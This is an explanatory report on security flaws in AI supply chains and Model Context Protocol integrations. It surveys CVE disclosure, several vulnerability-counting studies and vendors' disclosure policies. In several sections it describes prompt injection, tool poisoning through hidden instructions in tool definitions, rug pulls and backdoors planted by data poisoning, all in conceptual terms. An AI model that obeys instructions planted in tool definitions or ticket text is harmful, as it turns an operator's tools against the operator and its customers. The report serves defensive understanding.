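# Supply-chain vulnerabilities in AI systems and the risks of Model Context Protocol integrations

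## AI supply chains, vulnerability disclosure and the Model Context Protocol

The supply chain of an AI system consists of its third-party components, which are all the parts its operator did not make, and the people and services that build, publish and update them. Most AI products contain many such components. A company that gives its staff a chat assistant typically rents a language model from a provider, installs open-source packages, downloads a smaller model for document search, and connects the result to its email and databases. A flaw in any of these becomes a flaw in the company's product, and often the company can only install somebody else's fix or remove the component.

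An AI system's supply chain has five kinds of components. Packages are libraries of ordinary code that developers download from public registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). Installing one package usually installs others that it depends on. Model files hold the weights of a trained model, and some file formats can also hold code that runs when a program loads the file. Datasets contain the material used to train a model or the documents that a system searches before it answers. Hosted services run on another company's machines and are usually commercial language models that the operator reaches over the internet. Tool servers are programs that let a model act, for instance by searching a mailbox or querying a database. Many tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data.

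*Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) points out that the AI supply chain differs from that of conventional software because it includes models, datasets and specialised platforms. A reviewer can read a package's source code line by line, but can't read a file of several billion weights that way. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) divides a language-model system into three layers: a data layer that collects and stores text, a model layer that trains and runs models, and an application layer that connects models to users and other systems. It places MCP in the application layer, alongside gateways such as LiteLLM, a library that gives developers a common way to call many providers' models.

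### From private report to CVE record

A vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone break a product's security, for instance by reading other people's data, running their own code on the machine or making the service fail. Nguyen and colleagues use a broader term, "AI security issue", for any condition, hostile or accidental, that undermines the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system. A model that leaks private training data has a security issue in this sense, but there may be no faulty code to fix, and the usual procedure for reporting vulnerabilities was developed for code that can be fixed.

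In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw first reports it privately to the software's maintainers, either directly or through a bug-bounty platform such as huntr, which pays finders for flaws in AI software. The maintainers reproduce the flaw, write a fix and agree a publication date with the finder. Meanwhile, an organisation authorised to number vulnerabilities, as GitHub and many software vendors are, reserves an identifier. On the agreed day, the maintainers release the fixed version and the numbering organisation publishes a record in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. If the maintainers do nothing, the finder publishes anyway after a set period, commonly 90 days.

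A vulnerability identifier such as CVE-2025-6514 contains the year and a serial number. According to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025), this flaw let a malicious server run code on the machine of anyone who connected to it through mcp-remote, a package with more than 437,000 downloads. Two labels usually accompany an identifier. A CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) number gives the type of weakness. CWE-502, for example, covers programs that rebuild objects from untrusted data, a common mistake in code that loads model files. A CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) score rates severity from 0 to 10, and scores of 9.0 or above are critical.

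The identifier exists because the same flaw often appears in several sources. Wang and colleagues collected 4,157 raw entries from seven sources, including huntr, GitHub's advisory database, the CVE catalogue and security companies' publications. After they removed hundreds of duplicates and all entries that were irrelevant or too old, 529 vulnerabilities remained.

Vulnerability databases can also be slow to disclose flaws. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier research in which disclosure through the databases took as long as 392 days, and they contrast this with the response to the compromise of Ultralytics, a widely used computer-vision package. Attackers exploited a flaw to publish versions of the package that secretly mined cryptocurrency on users' machines. Developers on GitHub reported a discrepancy in the copy on PyPI and worked out the cause in a thread with more than 150 interactions,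 while other projects that depended on the package detected the mining independently. One maximum and one incident do not establish a typical delay, but a team that acts only on CVE records will sometimes act after everyone else. Operators must also install a published fix before it can protect them.

### Pre-deployment flaws and run-time attacks

A pre-deployment flaw is a weakness in a component or its configuration that exists before the system serves users. It may be an accidental bug, a careless setting or something an attacker planted. A run-time attack comes through the inputs of a running system. The best-known example is prompt injection, in which text that the model reads as data makes it follow an attacker's instructions. The two differ in how the weakness entered the system rather than when the damage occurs, since attackers exploit most pre-deployment flaws while the system is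 running.

The distinction between supply-chain attacks and attacks through a model's inputs matters to defenders because different people carry them out and different controls stop them. Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues (2026), in *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems*, distinguish intermediaries who control a component on its way to deployment, such as model hubs and library maintainers, from end users, who meet the system only after the operator has applied its deployment-time controls. They list input validation, output filtering and permission control against end users, and perimeter and supply-chain controls against outsiders who tamper with what the operator installs. Errico and colleagues make much the same distinction for MCP. In their account, content-injection attackers can only write text where a model will read it, such as in a support ticket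 or a calendar entry, while supply-chain attackers publish or alter the server and so can run code on the user's machine.

Some cases are both supply-chain and run-time problems. Every tool comes with a tool definition (its name, description and input format), which the model reads when choosing what to call. In tool poisoning, an attacker hides instructions to the model inside that definition. The operator installs them with a component before deployment, and they work like a prompt injection at run time. A rug pull is a harmful change to a component that users have come to trust, so it reaches a system that passed its checks long before. Batzolis and colleagues treat updates as a separate stage because updates often spread automatically and without manual review. Some CVE records also cover libraries that execute whatever code a model writes. An attacker exploits such a flaw through prompt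 injection, but the library's maintainers are the ones who can fix it.

Most of these cases can be classified by who supplied the harmful content. If it came from a component's publisher, or from someone who had taken over the publisher's account, the problem belongs to the supply chain and the operator can look for it before connecting. If a stranger wrote it and a non-malicious component merely passed it on, inspecting the component will not reveal it. The unsafe library fits both categories because its publisher supplied the flaw and a stranger can supply the text that triggers it. Anyone comparing the number of "component flaws" with the number of "attacks on models" has to decide where to count such cases.

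### How the Model Context Protocol works

When Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, it said that every new data source needed its own custom connection to an AI system. Connecting ten applications to twenty data sources could require up to 200 connectors. With a shared protocol, each application and each source implements the protocol once, for a total of 30 implementations. David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers created MCP at Anthropic, which published it as open source along with ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub, Git, Postgres and other systems.

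Three participants make up a connection. The MCP host is the AI application, for example the Claude Desktop app or the code editor Visual Studio Code. The MCP server is the program that offers tools. Between them stands the MCP client, a part of the host that holds the connection to one server; a host with four servers runs four clients. The documentation of the Model Context Protocol (2026) describes the exchange that follows:

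1. The client asks the server for its list of tools, and the server returns a definition for each. A weather tool's definition might give the name "weather_current", a description of what the tool does and when to use it, and an input format with a required location and an optional choice of units.
2. The host merges the definitions from all its servers into one list and makes that list available to the language model.
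3. When the model decides to use a tool, the host intercepts the call and routes it through the right client to the right server.
4. The server does the work and returns the result, which the host adds to the conversation for the model to read.

A server can change its tools while the host is using them. A client can subscribe to notices of these changes, but the protocol does not guarantee delivery, so the documentation also advises clients to request the tool list again periodically. Servers can also offer resources (data such as file contents) and prompts (reusable templates for talking to a model).

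One design principle in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) is that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The host keeps the conversation and passes each server only what it needs. This makes the host responsible for most of the security. MCP covers only the exchange of messages, not how an application uses its model or manages what the model reads. Errico and colleagues object that the protocol specifies communication without enforcing authentication or access control. The earliest specification had no authentication mechanism. MCP added support for OAuth, a common standard for giving one service limited access to another, in March 2025, but Errico and colleagues found that operators often left it unused.

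Messages have the same meaning over either of two transports, STDIO and Streamable HTTP. With STDIO, the host launches the server as a program on the same machine, which Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) calls a "client-launched subprocess", and the two exchange messages through the program's standard input and output. The outside code therefore runs on the operator's machine, by default with the same permissions as the user who started the host. With Streamable HTTP, the server usually runs elsewhere, often for many customers at once, and the host reaches it over the web. A remote server's code stays with its provider, who sees only the requests that arrive but can change the code at any time without the operator installing anything.

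### The registry, the maintainers and the current version

Anybody can publish an MCP server. The Model Context Protocol project opened a public registry in preview on 8 September 2025 to make servers easier to find (Model Context Protocol, 2025), and the Model Context Protocol documentation still labels it a preview. The registry holds metadata reported by the servers' maintainers, while the programs themselves are hosted on services such as npm, PyPI and GitHub. Companies can build private registries with stricter criteria on top of the public registry. After entries are published, users can flag those that contain spam, malicious code or impersonations, and the registry's maintainers remove them. According to Errico and colleagues, publishers must prove that they own a GitHub repository or a web domain, but nobody reviews the code. A listing is therefore evidence of who published a server,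 but not that the server is safe.

In December 2025, Anthropic donated the Model Context Protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation that Anthropic co-founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. According to the Model Context Protocol (2025) announcement, the foundation's board decides on budgets, members and new projects, while each project keeps control of its technical direction. The protocol's governance rules give technical authority to individuals rather than companies. Two lead maintainers, Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, have the final say; six core maintainers steer the specification; and further maintainers look after the software development kits (SDKs), the official libraries developers use to build clients and servers. Anyone who wants to change the specification submits a written proposal. The maintainers can change the standard and the official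 libraries, but they have no power over the hosts or the thousands of servers that others have written.

As of December 2026, the current specification is version 2026-07-28, named after its release date. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) counts it as the fifth version. Its main change was to make the protocol stateless. Earlier versions opened a session with a handshake, but now every request carries its own protocol version and capabilities, so any copy of a server can answer it. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release post, the new version also tightened the authorisation rules and marked several features for retirement, including sampling, which let a server request text from the host's model. Those features will keep working for at least twelve months. The protocol's maintainers have since moved to two releases a year and plan the next for 30 March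 2027.

Older versions remain in use, and much of the security research on MCP describes them, including the work of Errico and colleagues, which used the June 2025 revision. MCP has a large installed base. According to a November 2026 anniversary post reproduced in Releasebot's *Model Context Protocol Release Notes* (2026), its SDKs had been downloaded 5 billion times, more than 4.5 billion of them in the preceding year. Automated builds download the same library repeatedly, so the number of people or companies downloading the SDKs is unknown but far smaller.

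### An example assistant

Consider an invented company, Marlow Freight, whose developers have built an internal assistant for its staff. They wrote the host application themselves. The main parts that came from outside are these:

| Component | Kind | Supplier | Where it runs | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Hosted service | Commercial AI provider | Provider's machines | Everything the host sends it |
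| Gateway library | Package | Open-source project, through PyPI | Marlow's server, inside the host | The provider's access key, every prompt and reply |
| Document-search model | Model file | University group, through a public model hub | Marlow's server, inside the host | The staff handbook and other internal documents |
| Git server | MCP server, STDIO | Open-source project | Marlow's server | Source code |
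| Database server | MCP server, STDIO | One volunteer developer | Marlow's server | Customer and shipment records, through a stored password |
| Ticketing server | MCP server, HTTP | Vendor of the ticketing software | Vendor's machines | Support tickets, including text that customers wrote |
| Email server | MCP server, HTTP | Small start-up | Start-up's machines | Staff mailboxes, with the right to send |

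The table leaves out the MCP SDK inside the host and the packages that these parts depend on. A bill of materials, a machine-readable list of components and their versions, would include both.

Suppose a dispatcher asks the assistant to find the customers affected by the fault described in ticket 4127 and email them an apology. The host sends the request through the gateway library to the hosted model, along with the tool definitions of all four servers. The model calls the ticketing tool, which adds the customer's description of the fault to the conversation. The model then queries the database for matching shipments and calls the email tool with a list of addresses and a draft. By the time the apology goes out, the model has read text from four server publishers and a customer nobody at Marlow has met. The volunteer's database program has also run on Marlow's own server with a password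 to the customer records.

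## Reading the vulnerability record: how much of it concerns components

Sorting the CVE catalogue can help test whether component flaws outnumber attacks on models. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, did this for about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025. An actor-critic system of language-model agents, in which one agent proposes a label and another criticises it, gave each record one of three labels: not about AI, AI supply chain, or adversarial AI. The supply-chain label covered traditional software vulnerabilities in the components used to build AI systems, and the adversarial label covered attacks on models, such as prompt injection or poisoned training data.

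The agents marked about 2,010 records, or 1.57% of the catalogue, as relevant to AI. Two thirds of these (roughly 1,340, or 1.05% of the catalogue) were labelled as supply-chain flaws, and the rest (roughly 670, or 0.52%) as adversarial ones. The supply-chain label does not imply that anybody tampered with a component, since traditional vulnerabilities are mostly mistakes by the people who wrote the code.

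Because AI-relevant records are rare, the result is sensitive to small sorting errors. About 126,000 of the records were unrelated to AI. If the agents had wrongly given the supply-chain label to one in 200 of those, about 630 of the 1,340 supply-chain records would be mistakes, and without them the two classes would be nearly equal in size. Maugeri's abstract gives no error rate for the classifier.

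Studies that classify reports by hand also find more component flaws than attacks on models. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026), Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues collected 295 GitHub security advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mentioned language-model software, and labelled a random 100 from the relevant packages by hand. The labels came from a list of ten risks to language-model applications by OWASP, a software-security nonprofit. They marked 44 advisories as supply chain, 20 as excessive agency (a model with more power to act than is safe) and 18 as prompt injection.

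These categories overlap. Thirty-seven of the advisories carried more than one label, and six were labeled both supply chain and prompt injection. Every advisory in the sample concerned a published package, so a company that installed all of those packages would have 100 component flaws, including the 18 that an attacker exploits through a prompt.

Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, used a different criterion, which was whether a language model has to take part for the attack to work. Five researchers independently labelled 2,888 vulnerabilities in 230 open-source AI components, then settled their disagreements. Only 41 (1.4%) met the criterion. In 20 of these, the software executed code or expressions that a model had written.

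The test excludes many flaws that sound specific to AI. For example, a crafted model file could make Hugging Face's Transformers library run an attacker's code (CVE-2024-11394), but the code runs while the file loads, before the model has produced any output. Ma and colleagues left out cases with too little evidence, so 41 is a conservative count. They also applied the test to another team's dataset of 1,229 vulnerabilities, and 11 passed.

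### What is wrong with the components

Wang and colleagues studied 529 vulnerabilities, all from component projects, so their data can't confirm Maugeri's ratio. Their study is more useful for learning what kinds of flaws components have. They began with 567 open-source projects related to language models, each with more than 1,000 stars on GitHub, recent updates and an active issue tracker. The final set covers 77 of these projects. It leans towards software for which huntr pays bounties, because 348 of the vulnerabilities came from that platform.

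Two of the researchers independently labelled a tenth of the reports to test their categories. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 means chance agreement, 1 means perfect agreement), was 0.65. After they clarified the guidelines, kappa rose to 0.91 on another tenth, and it stayed above 0.8 for the full set. A third researcher settled disagreements.

The application layer had 50.3% of the vulnerabilities, the model layer 42.7% and the data layer 7.2%. The largest group, with 210 vulnerabilities, was applications and front ends, the programs in which people type their questions. Tools for logging and managing models had 124. Plugins and tool-calling software, the group closest to MCP, had only four, but most of the vulnerability reports predate the protocol.

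Wang and colleagues classified 431 of the flaws, or 81.5%, as ordinary software weaknesses:

- 121 were path traversals, in which an attacker gets a program to read or write files outside the folder it should use.
- 91 were injection flaws, in which the attacker's input ends up running as a command, a database query or a script.
- 76 were failures of access control, such as letting one user change another's data.

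Developers have known about all of these weaknesses for decades. MITRE, the nonprofit that maintains the CWE list, has a separate category for general software weaknesses that turn up in AI products, and path traversal is in it.

The other 98 flaws (18.5%) were specific to language-model systems, but few of them involved attacking a model. The largest group, 54 flaws, came from careless handling of model files, prompt templates and datasets, and 28 of those were in programs that loaded model files unsafely. Another 16 were in the tools that companies use to run models, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these were traditional problems in a new setting. Only 24 flaws, 4.5% of the total, involved prompt injection that made a model produce output the surrounding software then trusted. Ma and colleagues found a lower share, 1.4%, probably because many of their 230 components were machine-learning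 software unrelated to language models.

These figures suggest that a company like Marlow Freight should approach its first review of a component much like any other software review. A reviewer who checks how a program handles file paths, user input and permissions is already looking for most of the flaws in the dataset.

### Vulnerable versions on the internet

A published flaw matters only if somebody is running the affected version. Wang and colleagues selected 233 remotely exploitable vulnerabilities in 21 projects and worked out how to recognise each project's web pages. They searched FOFA, an index of internet-connected services, and found 353,211 matches, of which 63,243 responded when contacted. They compared the responding services' version numbers with the advisories and estimated that 28,870 (45.6%) had at least one of the vulnerabilities. The affected services had an average of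 between four and five.

Three projects accounted for 91.6% of the vulnerable services: Ollama, which runs models on a user's own machine; Open WebUI, a chat interface; and Dify, a tool for building AI applications. The 45.6% therefore mostly measures how quickly users of these three programs install updates. It also covers only services reachable from the public internet, so it is little evidence about AI systems inside company networks. A version number is also an imperfect sign of vulnerability, since some operators fix a flaw without changing the version or block the vulnerable function. Wang and colleagues did not try to break into the services, and their scan does not show how many had already been breached.

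### Why the totals differ so much

In *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues counted 2,130 AI-related records among the 48,164 in the CVE catalogue for 2025, or 4.42%, nearly three times Maugeri's 1.57%. They searched the catalogue for keywords and had a language model check the matches. They work for TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro, which sells protection against AI-related vulnerabilities.

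Part of the gap arises because the counts cover different periods. Girnus and colleagues' yearly totals add up to about 119,000 records of all kinds for 2021 to 2024, so Maugeri's 128,000 records probably end early in 2025 and miss most of that year, which was the busiest. TrendAI's AI share for 2021 to 2024 was 2.8%.

The rest comes mainly from the definition. TrendAI sorted its records into eight overlapping categories. The biggest, which covers graphics processors and other AI hardware, including Nvidia's drivers, holds 3,127 of the 6,086 AI-related records from 2018 to 2025. Without them, the AI share for those years falls from 2.7% to 1.3%. Including the drivers is defensible because most large models run on such hardware, but people also use them for video games and physics simulations. Marlow Freight rents its main language model, so the model's provider has to patch most of the drivers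 involved.

The two studies also define "supply chain" differently. The term covers two thirds of Maugeri's AI-relevant records but only 1.9% of TrendAI's, because Girnus and colleagues use it only for package managers, model registries and dependency handling. They put flaws in machine-learning frameworks, language-model tools and MCP servers in other categories. An operator who installs these products from outside would regard them all as third-party components, so the 1.9% figure far understates the share of component flaws.

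Fluency Security, another security vendor, counted only flaws in AI frameworks and their implementations, leaving out secondary tools. It found four for 2024, all involving prompt injection, while TrendAI counted 1,583 for the same year.

| Count | What it includes | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency Security | AI frameworks and their implementations, without secondary tools | 2024 | 4 records |
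| Girnus and colleagues | Eight categories, including graphics drivers | 2024 | 1,583 records, 3.87% of all CVE records |
| Girnus and colleagues | The same eight categories | 2025 | 2,130 records, 4.42% of all CVE records |
| Maugeri | Traditional flaws in AI components, plus attacks on models | 2021–2025 | About 2,010 records, 1.57% of all CVE records |
| Wang and colleagues | Popular open-source language-model projects | From late 2022 | 529 vulnerabilities, 4.5% of them through model output |
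| Ma and colleagues | Flaws that need a language model's participation | 2023–2025 | 41 of 2,888 vulnerabilities in AI components |

Automated sorting also introduces errors. TrendAI's MCP category has 102 records, of which 95 are from 2025 and none from 2024. The other seven must date from 2023 or earlier, before MCP existed, so they are presumably about something else. The conclusion that MCP flaws appeared suddenly in 2025 still holds, but these errors suggest that the smaller categories are less exact than the report's percentages imply.

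The yearly trend also depends on who is looking for flaws. TrendAI's count of AI-related records rose from 194 in 2020 to 539 in 2021, and Girnus and colleagues attribute the jump to Google's security audits of a single machine-learning framework, TensorFlow.

### Counts for 2026

In *The number of vulnerabilities within AI services surged tenfold* (2026), the security company Kaspersky reports 935 vulnerabilities in AI and language-model services in the second quarter of 2026, ten times as many as in the last quarter of 2025. The earlier figure was therefore roughly 90, while TrendAI's quarterly average for 2025 was above 500. Kaspersky is clearly counting a narrower group of products, so the two series don't form a single trend. The number of critical flaws in Kaspersky's count rose almost fivefold, to 119, so the critical share roughly halved.

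The whole catalogue has also grown much faster. In *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) counted 89,749 CVE records from January to October 2026, against 39,638 in the same months of 2025. They link the increase to AI systems that search for vulnerabilities in all kinds of software, though few records list the tool used to find the vulnerability.

This growth has made two parts of TrendAI's forecast incompatible. In early 2026, Girnus and colleagues expected 2,800 to 3,600 AI-related records for the year and thought the AI share could pass 5%. But 5% of the records from the first ten months is already almost 4,500, more than the top of that range. If the number of AI-related records falls within the range, it will have risen by at least 30% in 2026, but the AI share will have fallen.

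It is harder to say whether attacks on models make up a growing part of the record. Maugeri noticed more disclosures of flaws with adversarial implications from 2024. TrendAI's category for agentic AI (systems that act on their own) grew from 74 records in 2024 to 263 in 2025, while its hardware category grew by only 21.6%. However, "agentic" describes the product, not the attack, and many flaws in agent software are likely to be the same path traversals and missing permission checks found in other software. Showing a trend would require applying the same definition to each year's records, and TrendAI's later counts use different categories from Maugeri's.

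### Severity, exploitation and harm

Counting vulnerabilities gives a trivial flaw the same weight as a disastrous one. Severity scores could correct for this, but nearly half of TrendAI's records (2,829 of 6,086) have none. Records scored high or critical make up 48.9% of the scored records, or 26.2% of all records. The TrendAI report gives both percentages, and a vendor could quote either.

Flaws that involve the model may be rare but unusually severe. Ma and colleagues found that 51.2% of their 41 cases were critical, a higher proportion than in any of their comparison groups. The size of the difference is uncertain because the paper's abstract and body give different margins and the sample is small. The high proportion makes sense because in many of these cases the software runs whatever code or query the model produces. A team that ranked risks only by the number of records would put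 these flaws near the bottom.

The security company Expel, which sells monitoring and response services, examined more than 1,250 CVE records for products from 50 AI vendors and put "actual AI exploitation evidence" at 4.2%. Some of that evidence is strong, such as a listing in the catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Expel also counted public demonstration code, which shows that an attack is possible, and high EPSS scores, which estimate the probability that someone will exploit a flaw within 30 days. Neither shows that an attack has taken place.

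The 4.2% figure is also doubtful because it may mostly reflect how many vulnerabilities Expel chose to highlight. Expel published details for ten AI tools. Nine of them have exactly three vulnerabilities with exploit evidence, and Expel described three top vulnerabilities for each. For the tenth, Langflow, both numbers are six. Together the ten tools have 33 vulnerabilities with exploit evidence out of 770, or 4.3%, which is very close to the headline figure.

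For comparison, The Next Web reports that the vulnerability-intelligence firm VulnCheck looked at 1,061 flaws that people had found in all kinds of software with the help of AI, and could confirm exploitation of 14, or 1.3%. That is roughly the rate for all vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck required confirmed exploitation and Expel did not, so comparing their percentages can't establish that flaws in AI products attract three times as many attacks as others.

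Most published vulnerabilities never become an emergency. At a forum held by the CVE Program (2026), Jerry Gamblin of the research company Empirical Security argued that the catalogue exists to give flaws names and its growth is not evidence of growing danger. Other speakers noted that disclosures were increasing much faster than the number of flaws attackers exploit.

Operators have little time to respond to the minority of flaws that attackers do use. Lbath and colleagues studied flaws, across all kinds of software, that CISA listed as exploited within 90 days of the CVE record's publication. The median delay between the record and the listing was two to five days in every year since 2022. CISA listed 24 to 30% of each year's entries on or before the day the record appeared. A company that reviews new records once a month will miss the start of many of these attacks.

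None of the studies measures how many people were harmed. A CVE record describes the affected product and the weakness but has no field for the number of victims. A flaw that exposes thousands of companies' customer data therefore counts the same as a flaw in an abandoned project with no users. Unreported flaws are not counted, and according to *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025), AI vulnerabilities are harder to classify and report because they often fall outside traditional threat models.

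## Why published reports favour component flaws

Component flaws could outnumber attacks on models in the CVE catalogue because components contain more flaws, or because the reporting system records a flaw in a component more readily than a weakness in a model. If components are the weaker part, they deserve most of an operator's attention. But if the catalogue mostly reflects what people are able to report, a hosted model with no CVE records could be riskier than a library with twenty.

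### Young code, shared parts and broad permissions

AI components are likely to have many flaws because much of the software is new and changes quickly, so its developers often repeat mistakes that older projects fixed years ago. In July 2026, some participants at the CVE Program's forum mentioned supply-chain problems from immature AI libraries. Developers also reuse each other's parts, and a product inherits the flaws of everything it contains. Nguyen and colleagues describe a discussion about llama-cpp-python, a library for running language models, in which an old dependency exposed the project to an injection flaw (CVE-2024-34359).

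Broad permissions turn more mistakes into vulnerabilities. A file-handling bug is mostly a nuisance in a program that can only read its own folder, but the same bug in Marlow Freight's database server could expose the customer records. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar problem in Keras Tuner, a machine-learning tool whose build process used credentials with permission to change everything in its repository. An attacker who compromised one dependency could have used those credentials to publish malicious packages.

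Developer discussions are a useful test of the first explanation because anyone can start one without a vendor's approval or a CVE identifier. Nguyen and colleagues collected about 2.2 million posts from GitHub and the model hub Hugging Face, and trained a classifier to pick out the ones about security. On 100 hand-labelled posts without obvious security keywords, the classifier scored 0.79 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The final collection had 312,868 discussions. The researchers then read a sample of 753 and labelled the issues and solutions in them:

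| Theme | Issues | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| System and software | 945 | 369 |
| External tools and ecosystem | 339 | 289 |
| Model | 164 | 33 (main types only) |
| Data | 77 | 6 (main types only) |

The first two themes account for 84% of the issues. They include 325 compatibility problems that few security teams would call vulnerabilities, such as a crash when a program opens a file type it doesn't recognise. Without these problems, the share is still 80%.

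This supports the first explanation, although the sample favours component flaws too. The sample covers public projects, where people post about code they have installed. Someone who gets a dangerous answer from a commercial chatbot has little reason to report it on GitHub. Most of the classifier's training examples also came from a search for words like "vulnerability" and "CVE", which developers use mainly for conventional flaws.

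Only 320 of the 312,868 discussions, about one in a thousand, had a link to a CVE identifier. Many of the others describe no vulnerability, and several can describe the same one, so they are not necessarily gaps in the catalogue. But with so few links, the rules for which problems become records could easily change the mix of problems in the catalogue.

### Finding someone who will accept the report

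A researcher who finds a flaw needs somewhere to report it. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors, taken from the research firm Gartner's lists in nine product categories. They looked for each vendor's policy on bug-bounty platforms, through search engines and in security.txt files, which websites use to publish security contacts. For 96 vendors (36%), they found no reporting channel. Another 40% paid for valid reports, 16% accepted reports without paying, and the remaining 21 vendors (8%) gave only a contact address.

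The lack of reporting channels probably hides component flaws more than attacks on models. Only 8% of model providers had no channel, compared with 68% of vendors of data-science and machine-learning platforms. Selection at this first step would therefore reduce the share of component flaws in the catalogue, so it doesn't explain why the catalogue favours them.

A channel also doesn't guarantee a researcher legal protection or a prompt answer. Of the policies that did not mention AI, 18% offered a safe harbour, which gives researchers some protection from legal action, and 31% included commitments on response times. Both were more common in policies that mentioned AI, at 67% and 65%.

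What the policies accept has a stronger effect in the expected direction. Just 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI risks. Piao and colleagues extracted 140 mentions of specific AI problems from these policies and recorded whether the vendor accepted reports about each. Some of the results were:

| Problem | Mentions in scope | Mentions out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
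| Failures of authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Supply-chain flaws | 4 | 1 |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking (getting a model to break its safety rules) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Vendors accepted system-level flaws, which they defined by the security goal an attacker violates, in 91% of mentions, compared with 27% for jailbreaking. These percentages are based on small counts, and only five policies named the supply chain. The other vendors may still cover supply-chain flaws, since a vendor can accept a flaw in its model-loading code as an ordinary vulnerability.

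Piao and colleagues found that 17% of the vendors explain how to report AI problems, while 39% either have no reporting channel or refuse reports about AI problems. The other 44% accept vulnerability reports but have no rules about AI, though some of them fix AI flaws anyway. Cursor, which makes a code editor, had no AI rules in its policy but patched a flaw that let an attacker run code through a prompt injection. A researcher deciding whether to spend a week on a similar flaw would not have known in advance that Cursor would accept the report.

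Policies can lag years behind research. Academics published the first model-extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor stated that it accepted such reports until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. At least twenty companies updated their AI rules in 2024, and thirteen of them explicitly added AI vulnerabilities to their scope. New policies, rather than new attacks, may therefore explain part of the rise in adversarial disclosures that Maugeri noticed from that year.

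### Reproducing and fixing the flaw

Vendors gave different reasons for excluding AI problems. Eight wanted more evidence of a security impact, seven regarded the behaviour as expected, five could not reproduce it reliably, four considered the risk low and two had no way to patch it. Google, for example, argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible.

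If a prompt works once in ten attempts, a maintainer who tries it twice may close the report, but an attacker can keep trying. Google's point about the user's own session is reasonable for a chatbot that only produces text, but much weaker when the model can send email or when the prompt comes from a stranger's support ticket.

Models are hard to fix, however. Nguyen and colleagues found 201 issues about the security of dependencies and 192 solutions about dependencies and the supply chain. They found 164 model issues, but the main solutions for these (safer prompts and content filters) appeared only 33 times. The categories do not match one to one, but the gap is large. Piao and colleagues also cite earlier researchers who told several companies that an imperceptible change to a text's encoding could disrupt their language models. Most of the companies did not fix the problem at the time.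 Coordinated disclosure normally ends with a fixed version, and a vendor without one has little to announce.

### Qualifying for a CVE record

The CVE Program's 2024 rules apply to AI as they do to other technology, and board members on its podcast, We Speak CVE, described the assignment of identifiers under them as "technology neutral". Numbering organisations must still judge whether an AI problem is a vulnerability. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) for 1 October, its AI working group had drafted a playbook to help them, which covers issues such as prompt injection and the unsafe loading of model files. The group told the board that most issues arise in applications of models, not in the models themselves.

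NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* goes further and argues that models should rarely receive CVE records. Under its two proposed tests, the model must have failed at its intended function in a way that breaks a security property, and the problem must be specific enough to that model for an identifier to help users find and fix it. Most attacks fail both tests. Someone with unlimited access can jailbreak or copy any model, so a record for each model would only repeat that a known type of attack exists. NVIDIA sees a possible exception when someone has planted a backdoor in a model by poisoning its training data, because users can identify and replace that model file.

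NVIDIA compares attacks on models to SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts commands into a database query. The database works as designed, and the fault lies with the application that passed on the input. The comparison is less convincing for prompt injection, because a developer can reliably separate a database query from a user's text, but a language model reads its instructions and all other text as one stream. An application developer can limit the damage from prompt injection but often can't remove the cause.

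If numbering organisations follow NVIDIA's approach, the catalogue will by definition contain mostly component flaws. The same type of path traversal in ten programs can produce ten records, while a jailbreak that works on ten models may produce none. Flaws in models are also difficult to count, because there is no agreed way to decide whether similar jailbreaks are one flaw or several.

Whether a flaw gets a public record also depends on where the software runs. OpenAI can assign identifiers to vulnerabilities in its own products, and under its November 2025 policy it generally does so for flaws in software it distributes but not for flaws on its own servers (OpenAI, 2025). The policy also excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and misconfigurations. Customers have nothing to install when OpenAI repairs its own servers, so a record would be of limited use to them. As a result, Marlow Freight's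 gateway library can accumulate a long public history of flaws while its hosted language model has almost none. The start-up's email server could also have almost none, because it runs on the start-up's machines even though it is a third-party component.

In 2026, the CVE Program's main decision about AI concerned models that find vulnerabilities. Its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* will, for an initial six months, let leading AI companies assign CVE numbers to flaws they discover in other suppliers' software. The companies must provide reproducible evidence and have a person check each finding. If a supplier has no numbering organisation of its own, the AI company may publish a record after 72 hours unless someone else already has. The program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 5 August confirm that the pilot leaves the general rules for numbering organisations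 unchanged, so it did not settle which weaknesses of AI models qualify for a record.

### Where researchers look

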